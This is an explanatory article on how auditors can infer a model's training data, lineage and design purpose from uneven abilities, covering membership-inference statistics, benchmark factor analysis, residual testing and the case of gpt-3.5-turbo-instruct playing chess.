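# Inferring a Model's Training Data and Intended Use from Its Uneven Abilities

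## What can be inferred from a model's abilities

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material after training on a large collection of examples. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them, in large models) that determine what it outputs. Many developers release a model, or sell access to one, without saying what they trained it on or what they built it to do. Even where the law requires some disclosure, an outsider may want to check it. An outsider can always examine what the model does well, what it does badly, and which texts it can repeat. Regulators, court experts, rights holders and rival companies all have reasons to carry out such an audit.

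Most of the evidence on how much a model's behaviour reveals about its training comes from language models. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and adjusts its weights so that it gets slightly better at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word). Post-training then uses much less data to shape how the model behaves, such as whether it answers questions, follows instructions, or reasons at length before answering.

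Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful reference because its developers published how they trained it. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists pretraining, a "midtraining" stage and an extension to long documents. The later stages, known as post-training, are supervised fine-tuning (imitation of worked answers), preference tuning (training towards the better of two answers) and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how one shared base leads to both an instruction-following variant and a reasoning variant. Two models with the same pretraining can therefore end up with different strengths. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for the middle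 stages and 45 billion for post-training, so post-training accounts for less than 1% of the total.

Models trained this way are uneven in ways that people usually are not. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 succeeded 76% of the time when asked to form a word from the first letters of a list of words, but only 3% of the time when asked to use the second letters. A capability asymmetry is a strength or weakness that is out of line with a model's general level of ability. An auditor looks for asymmetries in the capability profile, which is the model's scores over many tasks read together. The auditor measures each asymmetry as a residual, the score on a task minus the score predicted from general ability. If a model's general ability predicts 60% on an Icelandic reading test and it scores 85%, the residual is +25 points, and the auditor may reasonably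 ask how much Icelandic text the developer trained it on.

### Five things an auditor may want to infer

- Whether the developer used one particular item. A journalist prompts a model with the first half of an article and the second half comes out word for word; Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, takes the example from an exhibit in the New York Times's suit against Microsoft.
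- Whether the developer used a whole dataset. The post-training data of the open model SmolLM3 include synthetic questions derived from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and with a closed model an auditor would have to infer that from its answers.
- The data mixture, meaning the shares of the training data that come from each kind of source. An education ministry might want to know how much of a model's corpus was in Swahili.
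- The model's lineage: the earlier models from which the developer copied it, trained it further or distilled it (distillation is training one model on the outputs of another). A start-up may advertise as its own a model that is someone else's published weights with a little extra training.
- The design purpose, or what the developer trained and tuned the model to do. A company might offer a general assistant that it had in fact tuned to find holes in software.

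Answering one of these questions seldom answers another. For example, a developer who trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model can end up with a system that repeats a newspaper's sentences, even though the developer never downloaded the newspaper.

### Levels of access

How much an auditor can infer depends on what the auditor can see. With the most limited access, usually called black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read the text that comes back. This was enough for *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) to study 13 models, including closed ones. The study drew eight answers to every question because a single answer may be luck. It estimates that a full run on one leading model costs about $500.

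Some services also return the probability the model gave to each token, which shows how close the model came to the right answer. Without these probabilities, a model that ranked the right answer second looks the same as one that ranked it ten-thousandth, because both fail the question.

An auditor who has the weights can study the computation inside the model. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) used this access to estimate how often a term occurred in the training data. They based the estimate on how well a simple linear formula reproduces the model's internal step from, say, "John Lennon" to "The Beatles". They calibrated the method on one open model, OLMo, and tested it on another, GPT-J, as if GPT-J's data were secret. The estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared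 with 42% for a method that used token probabilities and answer accuracy, and 31% for guessing the average. When they calibrated on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, the figures were 49%, 41% and 41%, so the method based on probabilities and accuracy did no better than guessing the average. Individual estimates could be far off. The method overestimated the count for the constellation Boötes, for example, by a factor of 346.

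The most an auditor can have is the developer's records, including the training corpus, but even these leave room for dispute about whether a particular text was included. Liu imagines a case, based on the California suit Tremblay v. OpenAI, in which a court lets the plaintiff inspect ten trillion tokens of training data. The plaintiff could easily search for the exact text, but the search would miss a paraphrase, a copy with different capitalization, or a Chinese translation, and the parties would still have to agree on whether any of those count.

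### How to express the error of a test

Suppose an auditor has a membership inference test, which checks whether a given text was in a model's training data. The null hypothesis, which the test may reject, is that the developer did not train on the text. Before using the test on a closed model, the auditor tries it on an open model whose training corpus is published, so the correct answers are known. The trial uses 1,000 texts from the corpus (members) and 1,000 similar texts from outside it (non-members).

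If the test flags 300 of the 1,000 members, its true positive rate is 30%. If it flags 10 of the 1,000 non-members, its false positive rate is 1%. Even at that low rate, an auditor who runs the test on 5,000 books that the developer never used should expect it to flag about 50 of them.

Most tests produce a score, and the auditor chooses the threshold above which a text is flagged. The AUC (area under the curve) describes the test without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. If three members score 9, 6 and 4, and two non-members score 7 and 3, the member scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. However, the AUC is a poor guide to how much a positive result proves. A test that identifies one member in five with certainty and guesses about everything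 else has an AUC of 0.6. A test that provides only very weak evidence about every text can have the same AUC, but it could not support an accusation about any single text.

The likelihood ratio is the better measure for that purpose. It is how many times more probable a finding is if the claim is true than if it is false. With the rates above, it is 30% divided by 1%, or 30. The probability that the claim is true also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test. If the odds were even, a positive result raises them to 30 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If the odds were 1 to 100, it raises them to 30 to 100, a probability of only 23%.

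All of these figures depend on the non-members being comparable with the text in dispute. An auditor who applies a rate measured on an open model to a closed one is also assuming that the rate still holds, and the other side will question that assumption.

### Why data leave traces in ability

Each passage in pretraining shifts the weights a little towards predicting that passage. These shifts add up for a pattern that recurs a million times, but when a pattern occurs only ten times, updates from other passages partly undo its few shifts between occurrences.

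*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) derives which features are best to keep in a simplified network that has room for a fixed number of them and trains on a mixture of tasks. It defines the utility of a feature as *u* = π × λ, where π is the share of examples that come from the task and λ is how much of the task the feature accounts for. The best network with room for *N* features keeps the *N* with the highest utility. For example, a common task might supply 90% of the examples and have features with λ of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, while a rare task supplies 10% and has features with λ of 1 and 0.5. The utilities are then 0.9, 0.45 and 0.09 for the common task and 0.10 and 0.05 for the rare one. The best network with room for two features keeps the first two from the common task. With room for three, it also keeps the main feature of the rare task, because that feature's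 utility of 0.10 is slightly higher than the 0.09 of the common task's third feature.

The idea came from older empirical work on models that are now long out of date. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each number appears in the Pile, the public corpus used to train GPT-J, and then tested the model on multiplication problems. With two worked examples in the prompt, it got 36% right overall, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the rarest tenth. For addition, where it got 88% right, the gap was 17 points. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times. This is a correlation, and common numbers also tend to be round ones that are easier to multiply, though that hardly explains why accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 24 and 23.

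Models also answer factual questions more accurately when more of their training documents contain the relevant fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took trivia questions and counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open multilingual model, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000. The rare questions don't seem to have been harder in themselves, since human accuracy on a second question set was highest where the documents were fewest. Kandpal and colleagues then deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many documents. Only about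 60% of the documents they counted were relevant to the question, but the retraining result is strong evidence of a causal link.

McCoy and colleagues tested whole tasks using shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every shift. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but 2% with a shift of 2. It reached 50% or more only for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the three most common in the public web corpus C4, and stayed below 3% for the other 22. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's undisclosed training data may differ from C4, with fewer of the online forums that use a shift of 13. They are inferring a data mixture from an uneven ability, and nobody outside OpenAI can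 check the inference.

A similar rule holds for image models. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, compared the performance of 34 models on 4,029 concepts with how often those concepts appeared in five training sets. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold increase in examples produced about the same gain. The trend held when they took a set of 200 million images and removed the 50 million most similar to the test images.

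In *Understanding Language Models Through the Lens of their Training Data*, Kandpal orders the language results from memorised text through arithmetic and facts to tasks, and points out that the more interesting the behaviour, the harder it is to count the relevant examples in the training data. One can count exactly how often the number 23 appears in a corpus, but only estimate how often the corpus illustrates a task.

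Because the relationship is logarithmic, a small error in measured accuracy becomes a large error when an auditor uses it to estimate the number of documents. In the BLOOM figures, accuracy rises by roughly ten points for each tenfold increase in documents, so a five-point error in the measured score puts the estimate off by a factor of about three. Even in good conditions, an auditor can infer only the order of magnitude from a model's abilities.

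### What reasoning models changed

These traces are weaker, but still present, in models that work through a problem in text before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their earlier study with OpenAI's o1. It scored 99.9% on the second-letter task, on which GPT-4 had scored 3%, and 100% on the first-letter task. The effect of task frequency returned when they made the tasks harder, for instance by having o1 sort words that all begin with the same letter into reverse alphabetical order. o1 also used far more tokens on the rare versions of some tasks, even where its accuracy was the same. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still depended on the answer, ranging from 47% when the hidden sentence was improbable to 92% when it was probable. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, had similar lapses. In a test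 reported in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), it reasoned correctly through an encoding with a shift of 3 and then gave a wrong final answer.

Newer evidence shows that a model that fails a factual question may have stored the fact but be unable to recall it. Calderon and colleagues tested storage and recall separately, which an ordinary quiz doesn't do. They tested storage by giving the model the opening of the Wikipedia passage containing the fact and having it supply the missing piece, and recall by asking about the fact in several ways without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, storage barely depended on popularity, at 99.5% for facts from the most-viewed pages and 94.5% for the least-viewed. Recall depended on it much more. Without reasoning, the model could recall 85% of the popular facts it had stored and 63%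 of the obscure ones. Reasoning cut that gap from 21 points to 12.5. Page views are only a proxy for frequency in the training data, and Wikipedia favours well-known subjects, so the storage figures probably overstate how much the models store.

A wrong answer from a strong model is poor evidence that the fact was missing from its training data, at least until the auditor has supplied context and allowed the model to reason. An auditor looking for signs of how often something appeared in that data will find them more easily by switching reasoning off or by counting the tokens the model uses.

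### Different histories, same abilities

All of these studies start with training data and examine the abilities it produces. An auditor has to infer the data from the abilities, and many different training histories can produce the same abilities.

A model that fails at a task may have seen too few examples of it, or it may have seen as many as a larger model that succeeded. Huang and colleagues inserted invented tasks at controlled frequencies into the pretraining data of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rare tasks. Models also learned a task less well when its examples came in widely spaced bursts, even at the same overall frequency.

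The stages of training can also substitute for one another. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning added more than 22 points on very hard problems when pretraining had included a limited number of moderately hard ones, but only a little when pretraining had already covered such problems well. A high score in mathematics could therefore come from a corpus with a lot of mathematics, or from one with less mathematics followed by a lot of reinforcement learning.

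Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of supporting documents in each of five public datasets. The rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. The facts a model has mastered are therefore weak evidence of which of those datasets the developer used, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Even word-for-word repetition of a passage does not prove that a model was trained on an exact copy of it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model and collected the 50-token passages whose second half it could complete exactly from the first. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them, because near-copies or shorter fragments remained in the data or because the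 text was predictable, like a sequence of numbers. When they also deleted passages with partial overlaps, the figure dropped to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on another model, found that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate.

Those percentages translate into likelihood ratios. The original model completed all of the passages because Liu and colleagues chose ones it could complete. A successful completion therefore gives a likelihood ratio of at most 2.5 (100% divided by 40%) for the claim that this exact passage was in the data, which is very weak evidence. For the looser claim that the passage or something close to it was in the data, the ratio is up to about 100. An auditor with such a completion can defend the looser claim but would struggle to defend the exact one, unless the text is so unusual that no near-copies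 of it are in circulation.

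## Measuring a capability profile and finding what stands out

An auditor who wants to use a model's strengths and weaknesses as evidence first has to show that they are real. Every model does better on some tests than on others, partly because tests differ in difficulty and partly by chance. The auditor works mostly from scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most of the difference between two models' scores reflects a difference in general ability, so the auditor has to estimate that effect and subtract it before looking for particular strengths and weaknesses.

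### One factor dominates the scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models they have in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. These figures are rough, since a pair needed only five models in common to be included. A wide range of release dates can also raise the correlations. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

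Principal component analysis shows how many separate dimensions a table of scores has. The analyst first rescales the scores so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. The method then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, which is the first principal component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With two benchmarks whose correlation is 0.8, the first component is the sum of the two scores and accounts for (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90% of the total variance. The second is the difference between the scores and accounts for the other 10%. The first component measures how good a model is overall, and the second shows which benchmark it does better on, relative to other models.

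If every pair of *k* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance. For twelve benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, that is 81%. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports nearly the same share in a July 2026 copy of the leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The average correlation among its twelve benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance across the 96 entries with complete scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor with 75% of the variance for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, but its data come from the same leaderboard, so it does not independently confirm Zhu's result.

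The share was lower, about half, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used the data behind Epoch's general index of ability. Epoch kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. For models with several reasoning settings, it used the best score. It then filled in each missing score with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. The benchmarks' weights on the first component were all positive and fairly even. Among the main benchmarks, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

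Epoch then used parallel analysis, which runs the same procedure on a table of random numbers with the same shape, to see how large a component chance can produce. The second component was borderline, and later ones looked like noise. The second component's largest positive weights were on agentic benchmarks, in which a model operates a computer or carries out a long job: The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37) and OSWorld (0.35). Its largest negative weights were on two visual benchmarks, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26).

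The five models highest on this component were all from Anthropic: two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o, and o4-mini. The method had no information about who made each model, so this split by developer is better evidence than the component's size that the component is real. However, a Claude model's missing scores were filled in from similar models, which were probably often other Claude models, and this would exaggerate any similarity among them.

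The number of components a study finds depends heavily on its models and tests. Zhu's second component fell well short of the chance threshold (0.91 against 1.57, in units of one benchmark's variance). Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles and kept five factors, although the largest explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. With more models, chance patterns are smaller, so weaker factors become detectable. The ADeLe Team, who promote a rival evaluation method, add that an ability that every model in the sample has, or that every model lacks, cannot appear as a component because it creates no differences between them.

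### What the benchmarks measure

A model can do well on a benchmark labelled "reasoning" without being good at reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) discusses this as a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. One check is whether the test's results agree more with other tests of the same ability than with tests of different abilities. Zhu cites the paper's review of 445 benchmarks, only 53% of which came with any evidence of construct validity.

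*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined results from 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Knowledge benchmarks correlated with reasoning benchmarks about as strongly as with one another, and summarisation was the only capability label that was distinct from the others. A single ability score also predicted individual answers about as well as separate scores for knowledge and reasoning did. In a subset of the benchmarks, two benchmarks with the same answer format (multiple choice, exact match, or marking by another language model) tended to agree, and this effect was about twice as strong as that of sharing a capability label.

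BBQ-accuracy, a widely reported measure of social bias, correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can get it wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning.

Desai and colleagues did not subtract general ability before comparing labels, so they may have missed finer differences. Zhu looked for such differences by predicting each of four benchmarks of paid or agentic work from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. The improvement appeared only with linear methods and reversed with tree-based ones, and the four benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. A profile therefore probably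 holds a little information beyond the general level, and benchmark names are a poor guide to it.

The ADeLe Team instead defines 18 abilities in advance and rates how much of each a question requires. By this measure, nine of the 14 benchmarks they examined had a validity of 0%, and the best had 40%. On unfamiliar tasks, the ratings predicted which questions a model would get right with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.85, depending on the model. Without adopting the whole system, an auditor can still group questions by the abilities they require.

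### Putting models and tests on one scale

A simple average is misleading when models have taken different tests, because a model that has taken only easy ones looks strong. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

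expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. Fitting the equation to all the known scores gives estimates of *C*, *D* and α, with a margin of uncertainty. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

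Two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4) can behave quite differently:

| Model's index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

How much the questions vary in difficulty helps explain such differences. As *a benchmark is a sensor* points out, a thousand questions of similar difficulty separate models near that level very well, while mixing difficulties covers a wider range less precisely.

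The same residual can mean different things on benchmarks with different slopes. If a model with an index of 150 scores 8 points above expectation on both ARC-AGI and WeirdML, it is performing like a model at about 152 on ARC-AGI but about 154 on WeirdML. Noise also varies with the expected score. In Epoch's formula it is greatest at 50%, so a benchmark with a standard deviation of 10 points there has a standard deviation of 6 points at 90%. Residuals are therefore comparable only after the auditor divides each by the standard deviation for that benchmark at that expected score.

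In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted one formula to scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks and looked at where its predictions were wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this "weak evidence" that the developers optimised for different things.

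Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* has since turned such residuals into a regular measurement. It keeps the difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates a model's capability from its results in one field. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does mathematics as well as expected of a model with a general index of 160. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude, including recent ones, have been above their general level in software. Most have been below it in mathematics, though Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point. This partly confirms the second component with a different method and newer models, although some of the benchmarks are the same.

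### From scores to a finding

The auditor should start by choosing comparison models of similar ability that were released within a few months of the audited one. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor, and recommends comparing models from the same period. Kearns found a similar effect for size, with the average correlation between tasks falling from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjusting for the number of parameters. The auditor should count models built on the same base as one, and exclude the audited model's relatives because they may share the trait under investigation.

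To judge whether a model's score on a task is unusual, an auditor should leave that task out of the estimate of general ability. Suppose the auditor instead uses the average of all five tests, and the model scores 20 points higher than expected on one of them. That raises the average by 4 points, so the model appears to be 16 points better than expected on that test and 4 points worse than expected on each of the others.

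The same arithmetic can mislead researchers, because subtracting an equally weighted average from five tests produces an average correlation of about −0.25 between the remainders, whether or not the models specialise. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) removed the first component, which weighted the benchmarks almost equally, from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. The remainders were mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor.

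The auditor then uses the comparison models to learn how general ability relates to the score on each task, and computes the audited model's residuals. The spread of the comparison models' residuals shows how large a residual is ordinary. When Zhu predicted the four work benchmarks from the average of the others, the typical error was nearly half a standard deviation of the scores, so every model will have many modest residuals.

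Screening many tasks also makes it likely that some residuals will be large by chance. If residuals follow a normal distribution, an unremarkable model has a 4.55% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above or below the prediction on any one task. Over 40 independent tasks, the chance of at least one such residual is 1 − 0.9545^40, or about 84%, and the auditor should expect about two. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tasks. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the auditor allows a 0.125% risk on each of the 40 tasks, which raises the threshold from about 2 standard deviations to 3.2.

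The model described earlier has a residual of +25 points on an Icelandic reading test. If the comparison models' residuals on that test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a residual of +25 is 2.5 standard deviations. For a single test chosen in advance, chance would produce a residual that large only 1.2% of the time. If the auditor picked Icelandic because it was the most striking of 40 tasks, chance would produce at least one residual that large 39% of the time, so the auditor can't yet treat the score as unusual.

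The auditor next gives all the models fresh Icelandic questions of the same kind. This round has only one test and one predicted direction, so a threshold of two standard deviations is reasonable. If luck in the two rounds is independent, the chance that any of 40 unremarkable tasks passes that threshold in both is about 4%. Two rounds also catch real strengths more often. A true strength of three standard deviations would pass both rounds about 71% of the time, but would pass the single threshold of 3.2 only about 41% of the time. The second residual is the one to report, and it will usually be smaller than the first because the auditor picked the task partly on the basis of a lucky score.

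Fresh questions also help show whether a model scores well only because it was trained on the test questions. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compares models whose pretraining data included test questions with models whose data did not. Supervised fine-tuning widened the gap between them on those tests, but not on a different benchmark of the same ability. After reinforcement learning, some of the advantage seemed to carry over to the different benchmark.

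Real tasks are rarely independent, and a small comparison group makes the standard deviation uncertain. With only ten comparison models, the rate of false alarms per task roughly doubles. To avoid both problems, the auditor can treat each comparison model in turn as if it were the one under audit and record its largest residual. With 20 comparison models, an ordinary audited model has a 1 in 21 chance, about 5%, of having the largest residual of all.

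### What distorts a profile

Public tables of scores are mostly empty. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 of 6,802 possible scores, or 19%. Epoch filled gaps with scores from similar models for its component analysis, which is tolerable in a study of broad patterns. This doesn't work for an audit, because scores copied from ordinary models will hide what is unusual about the audited model.

Available scores may overstate a model's abilities because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, developers may publish only their best results. Epoch tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards, which include both good and bad results. It also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively for well-known benchmarks. Such tuning raises the estimate of a model's general ability, so the model appears to have gaps on less famous tests. The choice of tests can have a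 similar effect. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two doubles its influence on the index, and that their own collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. With such a collection, a mathematics specialist will look like a capable generalist that is unusually weak at everything else.

The format of a prompt can matter as much as its content. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier benchmark study that, unlike theirs, showed models worked examples before each question. The rankings agreed well on ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74, but poorly (0.25) on four that required answers in an exact form. These numbers are rough because only three models appeared in both studies. Still, a model that writes "the answer is 12" where the scorer expects "12" will seem to lack an ability it has. Reading a sample of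 the failed answers usually reveals such formatting errors quickly.

Reasoning settings can distort a profile because extra reasoning helps some tasks more than others. If a developer reports mathematics at the highest setting and translation at the lowest, the profile will show a strength in mathematics that only reflects the difference in settings. The size of the general factor also depends on how a study handles settings. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared when Zhu counted each setting as a separate entry, and 90.2% with one entry per model. It is safest for the auditor to run every test on every model, with the same prompts and comparable reasoning settings. This takes more work than copying a leaderboard, but it also provides any missing scores.

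### One ability or many separate efforts

Epoch AI calls the two explanations for the general factor "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate and each requires its own work, but every serious developer trains for all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation.

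The history of AI contains evidence for both the deep and the contingent view. Early language models trained on loosely filtered web text overtook specialised systems at many language tasks, which suggests a deep ability. AlphaGo supports the contingent view, since it was better than any human at Go but could do nothing else. Epoch treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It is more persuaded by developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, though such data might also improve performance on other tasks.

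General progress over time explains part of the factor, but models of the same age still differ mainly in overall ability. When Krakauer subtracted the trend by release date from the scores of the 19 models, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Krakauer also reports that the factor weakened as reasoning models arrived, from 92% of the variance in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% from September 2024. However, the later figure is based on four models, and in Zhu's data from July 2026 the factor is as dominant as ever.

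Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks that no developer has trained for, to see whether the scores still follow general ability. This is hard because outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

For an auditor, the answer determines how much of a developer's work shows up in the residuals. Suppose a developer doubles the mathematics in its training data. If abilities are separate, the mathematics score might rise by 8 points while the others stay the same, and nearly all of the extra training shows up as a residual. If there is one deep ability, every score might rise by 4 points, and the mathematics residual would be close to zero despite the same change in data. The evidence suggests something in between. A residual that survives the checks is therefore a sign of something specific to the task, but its size will tend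 to understate the training behind it, and the absence of a residual is weak evidence about the data. On either view, a residual only compares a model with its rivals, so if every developer bought the same mathematics problems, no model's profile would show it.

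## Explaining an unusual strength

When a model does much better at a task than its general ability would suggest, an auditor can consider five main explanations. The answers may have been in the training data. The developer may have given the model practice at that kind of task. The data may have included a lot of related material. The skill may have carried over from training on something else. Or the model may lack the skill, and the product sends the question to an outside tool, such as a calculator or a chess program. Several of these can be true at once, but they predict different results on further tests.

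| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the data | Ask new questions, or show only the opening of an old one | The score drops on new questions, or the model completes the old one word for word |
| Practice at the task | Change the format, or give every model the same practice | The advantage disappears |
| Much related material | Ask new questions across the whole subject, in several formats | The advantage remains |
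| Transfer from another skill | Measure both skills in many models | Models unusually good at one are unusually good at the other |
| Outside tool | Change details of the prompt that would not matter to the tool | The score stays the same |

### The chess puzzle

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Users soon noticed that it could play chess. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes a test of this ability. Carlini gave the model the moves of a game so far in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the usual notation for chess games, and played whatever move it predicted next. The model beat Carlini, a casual player, and made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand moves. GPT-4, a more capable model in general, could not finish a game against Carlini without making several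 illegal moves.

*Debunking the Chessboard* estimates the model's Elo rating at about 1750, based on hundreds of games against chess programs. Other estimates were around 1800. Either rating is that of a good club player. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight returned to the question in November 2024 and played 13 models against the chess program Stockfish on its lowest setting. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did well. Rauno, in *Rauno's Shortform*, lists the four explanations that Dynomight proposed:

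- Any large enough base model (a model before post-training) can play chess, but training it to follow instructions destroys the ability.
- OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games.
- Some network designs suit chess better than others.
- Different kinds of data compete for a model's capacity, so what matters is the share of the data that is chess.

Dynomight's readers proposed further explanations. Some suspected that OpenAI was secretly passing the moves to a chess engine, while others suspected that it had fine-tuned the model on chess or that the cause was the way models split text into tokens.

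Carlini's tests from the year before are good evidence against a hidden engine. An engine chooses its move from the position on the board, however the players reached it. Carlini took puzzles from real games and used a program to find absurd but legal sequences of moves that led to the same positions. The model was only half as good at the puzzles when given the absurd sequences. Also, when White played the Bongcloud, a joke opening that brings the king out on the second move, the model replied by bringing out its own king. This is a terrible move, but people often play it to join in the joke. Both results are expected from a model that predicts what people would play next, but not from an engine.

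Memorised games don't fully explain the model's strength either. Carlini played a few dozen games that reached positions never seen online, and the model still played well.

That left the training data and the effects of post-training, which Dynomight's first experiment could not separate. Dynomight told every model that it was a grandmaster and asked for its next move in standard notation, according to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024). This is an odd prompt for a base model, which has learned to continue documents rather than follow instructions. Dynomight also restricted the open models to legal moves, while OpenAI's models had up to ten attempts before the software picked a legal move at random. The open models played badly even with this help, so their weakness went beyond making illegal moves.

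Dynomight then tried other prompts. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) reports that two changes brought GPT-4o, a chat model, almost up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. One gave the model three examples of move lists with a valid next move. The other had it repeat all the moves so far before adding its own, which made its answer resemble an ordinary game record. GPT-4o had therefore kept much of its chess ability through post-training, but the chat format had suppressed it. Similarly, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes a special prompt that enabled ChatGPT to checkmate Stockfish's level 1 in 25 moves.

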